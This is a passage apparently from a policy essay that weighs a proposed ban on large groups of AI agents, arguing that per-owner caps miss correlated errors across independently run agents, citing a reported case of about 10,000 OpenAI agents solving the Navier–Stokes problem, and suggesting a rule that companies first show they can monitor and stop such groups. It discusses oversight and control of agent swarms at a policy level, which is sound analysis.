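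A limit on the number of agents each owner can run would also miss swarms that nobody assembled. If 300 clinics each run one purchasing agent, all 300 agents can make the same mistake even though every clinic is well within the limit. A limit on the total number of agents in contact with each other would cover this case, but it would close most marketplaces to agents.

The ban would also prevent some valuable work. Davenport mentions that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, although OpenAI couldn't rule out that the agents had seen a human researcher's private work. A narrower rule could require a company to show that it can monitor and stop a large group of agents before it starts one. That would take account of Davenport's concern about scale while still allowing groups that someone can control.
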